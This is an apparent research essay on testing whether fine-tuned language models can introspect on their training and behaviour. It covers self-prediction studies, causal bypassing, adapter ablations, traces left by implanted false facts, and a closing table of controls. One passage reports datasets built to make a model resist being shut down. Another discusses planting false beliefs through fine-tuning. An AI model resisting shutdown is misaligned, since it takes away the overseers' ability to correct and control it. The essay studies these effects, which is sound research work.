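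A fine-tuned model could also infer what it was trained on from its own output. It could write a story, notice that the story is about a lighthouse, and answer "lighthouses". The training caused this report, so the third premise holds, but the fourth fails because anyone could have asked the model for a story and read it, as Goel and colleagues did for one of their baselines. The natural control is to give another model the same outputs and see whether it answers as well.

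Song and colleagues require a model's self-knowledge to be more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with equal or less computation. This standard is hard to apply to report adapters because the result depends on whether the computation used to train the adapter counts. One answer from a model with the adapter takes very little computation, but training the adapter required thousands of other fine-tuned models.

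### A model predicting its own answers

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and, before it could write an answer, asked about its likely answer, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then ran the prompt separately to see what the model actually answered.

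The models were poor at predicting their own behavior at first, so the team fine-tuned each one on up to 30,000 examples of it. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. If the examples contained everything the first model used to predict itself, the second should have done about as well, or better if it was more capable. But on new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples did not close the gap.

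The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training it to predict its own behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, it predicted its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent. If it had relied on a memorized description of its old behavior, it would have predicted the old behavior more often than the new.

The team suggests that the model internally computes the answer it would give, then works out the requested property from it. This would explain why it failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's tendency to give way to the user. Llama was correct 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was correct 76.5 percent of the time.

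These models are now old, but the result has not been overturned for short answers. Newer work on more varied questions found no consistent advantage. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models, for example, whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, a misleading addition to a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, but the model predicted that its answer would stay the same.

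Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the overall scores of three open models. The researchers then trained models to predict each other's behavior. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, which suggests that general ability mattered more than whether a model was predicting itself. An advantage for self-prediction did appear on one task in the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their training makes models better at predicting behavior but doesn't consistently give them privileged access.

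The two results are compatible if a model's advantage is limited to what it can compute while reading the question. The model can compute a short answer in that time, but probably not how often its answers would change over repeated attempts. Whether models have privileged access before fine-tuning is still an open question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves it undecided and proposes a test much like Binder and colleagues', in which a different model learns to predict the first model's responses.

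Even if a model can compute its own next answer, this gives it information only about its behavior, which many kinds of training could have produced.

### What someone with the training data could predict

Binder and colleagues count a fact that a model reports about itself as introspective only if a stronger model with access to the first model's training data could not report it. No correct report of what the training data contained can meet this condition, because the data contains the answer. For a report such as "my data was about lighthouses", the fair comparison is therefore with an outsider who has the model or its outputs but not the data.

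An outsider with the training data is a useful control for reports about the effects of training. Ye and colleagues used automated search to produce 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets with side effects that are hard to foresee, such as making a model resist being shut down. They then tested how well readers could predict the side effects of 64 datasets that varied in how surprising they were. Machine learning researchers were right 63 percent of the time and a leading language model 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

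Human readers are too weak a control. If the fine-tuned model reported an effect that experts had failed to foresee, it might just be better than they are at predicting the effects of the data, which it partly remembers. A stronger experiment would give the data to the original model, or to a more capable one, and ask what a model trained on it would do. If the fine-tuned model still reported effects that these models missed, it would probably be using information about how the training had changed it.

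### Two effects of the same training

A report can match a behavior without depending on it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that fine-tuning on risky choices might make a model choose risky options and, separately, call itself risk-seeking. The description would be accurate, but the model's way of choosing would not have caused it. They call this causal bypassing.

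Bypassing is a less serious problem for a report about training, since the training in question affected both the model's choices and its self-description. It matters when researchers use the report to learn about the model's behavior, or expect the report to stay accurate in new situations. If the two effects are separate, later training could change the model's choices without changing its self-description.

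In the comments on the post, a reader raised a related doubt about Lindsey's experiment, in which a model sometimes reported a concept that he had inserted into its activations. The reader compared the model to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play. One of his characters undergoes brain stimulation, so he has the character claim to see an aardvark. Similarly, the inserted concept might make a model more likely to mention it, and saying "yes, I notice something" would give it a way to do so.

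Lindsey ran a quick follow-up in which the model could name any concept if it noticed nothing. This let it mention the concept being tested without claiming to have detected it, and the results were similar. Researchers could ask for a training report in the same way: "If you were fine-tuned on a particular subject, name it. If not, name any subject you like." A model that is only inclined to mention lighthouses could then do so whether or not it said it had been fine-tuned on a particular subject.

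### Faithful and unfaithful checkpoints

Researchers can test the fourth premise directly by looking inside the model for a shared source of the behavior and the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using invented characters whose preferences are random weights, as in Plunkett and colleagues' earlier experiment. They trained open Qwen3 models on the characters' choices and never on reports.

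They measured two correlations as training went on. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights implied by the model's choices and the intended weights. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights the model states and those implied by its choices.

| Qwen3-32B | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model made good choices long before it could describe them. The questions and the characters were the same at both steps, so cues in the questions can't explain the improvement in its reports. The checkpoint test of SAR relies on the same reasoning. The model also had to state the weights immediately, in a new conversation, so it had none of its own choices to read. When the team let it reason in writing first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse, possibly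 because it could work through some choices and infer the weights from them. The fourth premise rules out this kind of inference.

The team then ran ablations, removing the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either end of the 64-layer network, to see what stopped working. Choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. This suggests that further training had moved the preferences to earlier layers, where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use them.

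Another experiment tested this explanation by controlling which layers could store the preferences. A 40-layer Qwen3-14B with an adapter on every layer learned the choices but could not report the weights accurately. When the team put the adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports were markedly better. I find this the most persuasive of their results because the reports improved when the storage location changed, without any practice.

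They also looked for a sign of faithful reporting that doesn't require reading the reports. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of each checkpoint, which gave 32 matched pairs. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

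The team also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The faithful adapters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their effect. The choices and the reports therefore relied on many of the same weights.

The two groups overlap too much for this to be a test of a single model. If the similarity scores followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen faithful adapter would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82 percent of the time. All the faithful adapters in this comparison were built on one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on another, so the 32 pairs are not 32 independent cases of a model becoming faithful. The later checkpoint had also trained for longer, which could affect the similarity in other ways. Atkinson and colleagues add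 that a faithful adapter with low similarity may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but don't come from the process they describe.

These reports were about preferences, but ablation would work for training reports too. Researchers could find the parts of an adapter that let a model complete the Tarn Skerry notice, remove them, and ask again whether the notice was in its training data. If the model still answered "yes" as often as before, the answer would probably be coming from something other than its memory of the notice. They would also need to remove other parts of the same size separately, to check whether damage alone changed the answer.

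### Whether planted models are too easy to read

All these tests use models fine-tuned for the purpose, and it may be unusually easy to detect what such models were trained on. Minder and colleagues compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals, including 20 trained on documents about implanted facts. They ran each pair on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average differences still pointed to its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary". When the team added these differences to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, the model wrote about cakes.

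The team gave this information to GPT-5, which then investigated each model with up to five prompts. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. Without the information, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. With the information, it gave a detailed and mostly correct account for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent without it.

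The likely cause is that all the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so a model can predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. Removing this constant part of the change made three small models worse at predicting the planted documents, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

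The whole design is open to the objection that a planted subject may be easier to report than ordinary training data. With Goel and colleagues' news models, for example, a report adapter might only have to name the subject that is always active. A commercial model trains on millions of subjects, and none would stand out in this way. Even if the reports in these experiments depend on the training, as all four premises require, the method could still fail on the models that people most want to question.

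The usual way to weaken the trace left by fine-tuning is to mix the planted documents with ordinary data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about each subject and added up to 80,000 web texts. Even one web text for every ten documents made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers, GPT-5's average grade stayed at or below the level for naming the broad subject. With two web texts per document, adding the differences to the activations had almost no visible effect.

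Mixing web text with the planted documents can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect was much smaller in the other two models tested. Researchers who add web text therefore have to check again whether the model has retained the facts.

Dilution may also weaken reports. When Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data, their models became less likely to name the implanted facts, even though they still believed them. This suggests that some of the earlier correct answers depended on the constant trace and not on any record of what the documents were. A good way to test this would be to train copies of a model on the same documents with increasing amounts of ordinary text and ask each copy for a report. If correct reports disappeared while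 retention stayed high, the undiluted experiments would be weak evidence about ordinary models.

### Controls for each rival explanation

Researchers use dilution to test whether a result applies to more ordinary training. To find out why a report is correct, they need a different control for each rival explanation.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The model says "yes" to any document of this kind | Withheld twins | It says "yes" clearly more often to planted documents than to their matched withheld partners |
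| The answer is a standard reply, or the question suggests it | Swapped contents | Copies trained in the same way on different contents give different answers, which change places when the contents do |
| The model reads the answer off its own writing | An outside reader of the outputs | The model answers better than another capable model that reads the same outputs |
| The model predicts the effect of its training from what it remembers of the data | An outside reader of the dataset | The model reports effects that a capable reader of the data does not predict |
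| The method of questioning supplies the answer | Successive checkpoints | With the same method throughout, correct reports appear only after the model has learned the material |
| The report and the behavior are separate effects of training | Ablation | Removing the weights behind the behavior also removes the correct report, while removing other weights of the same size does not |
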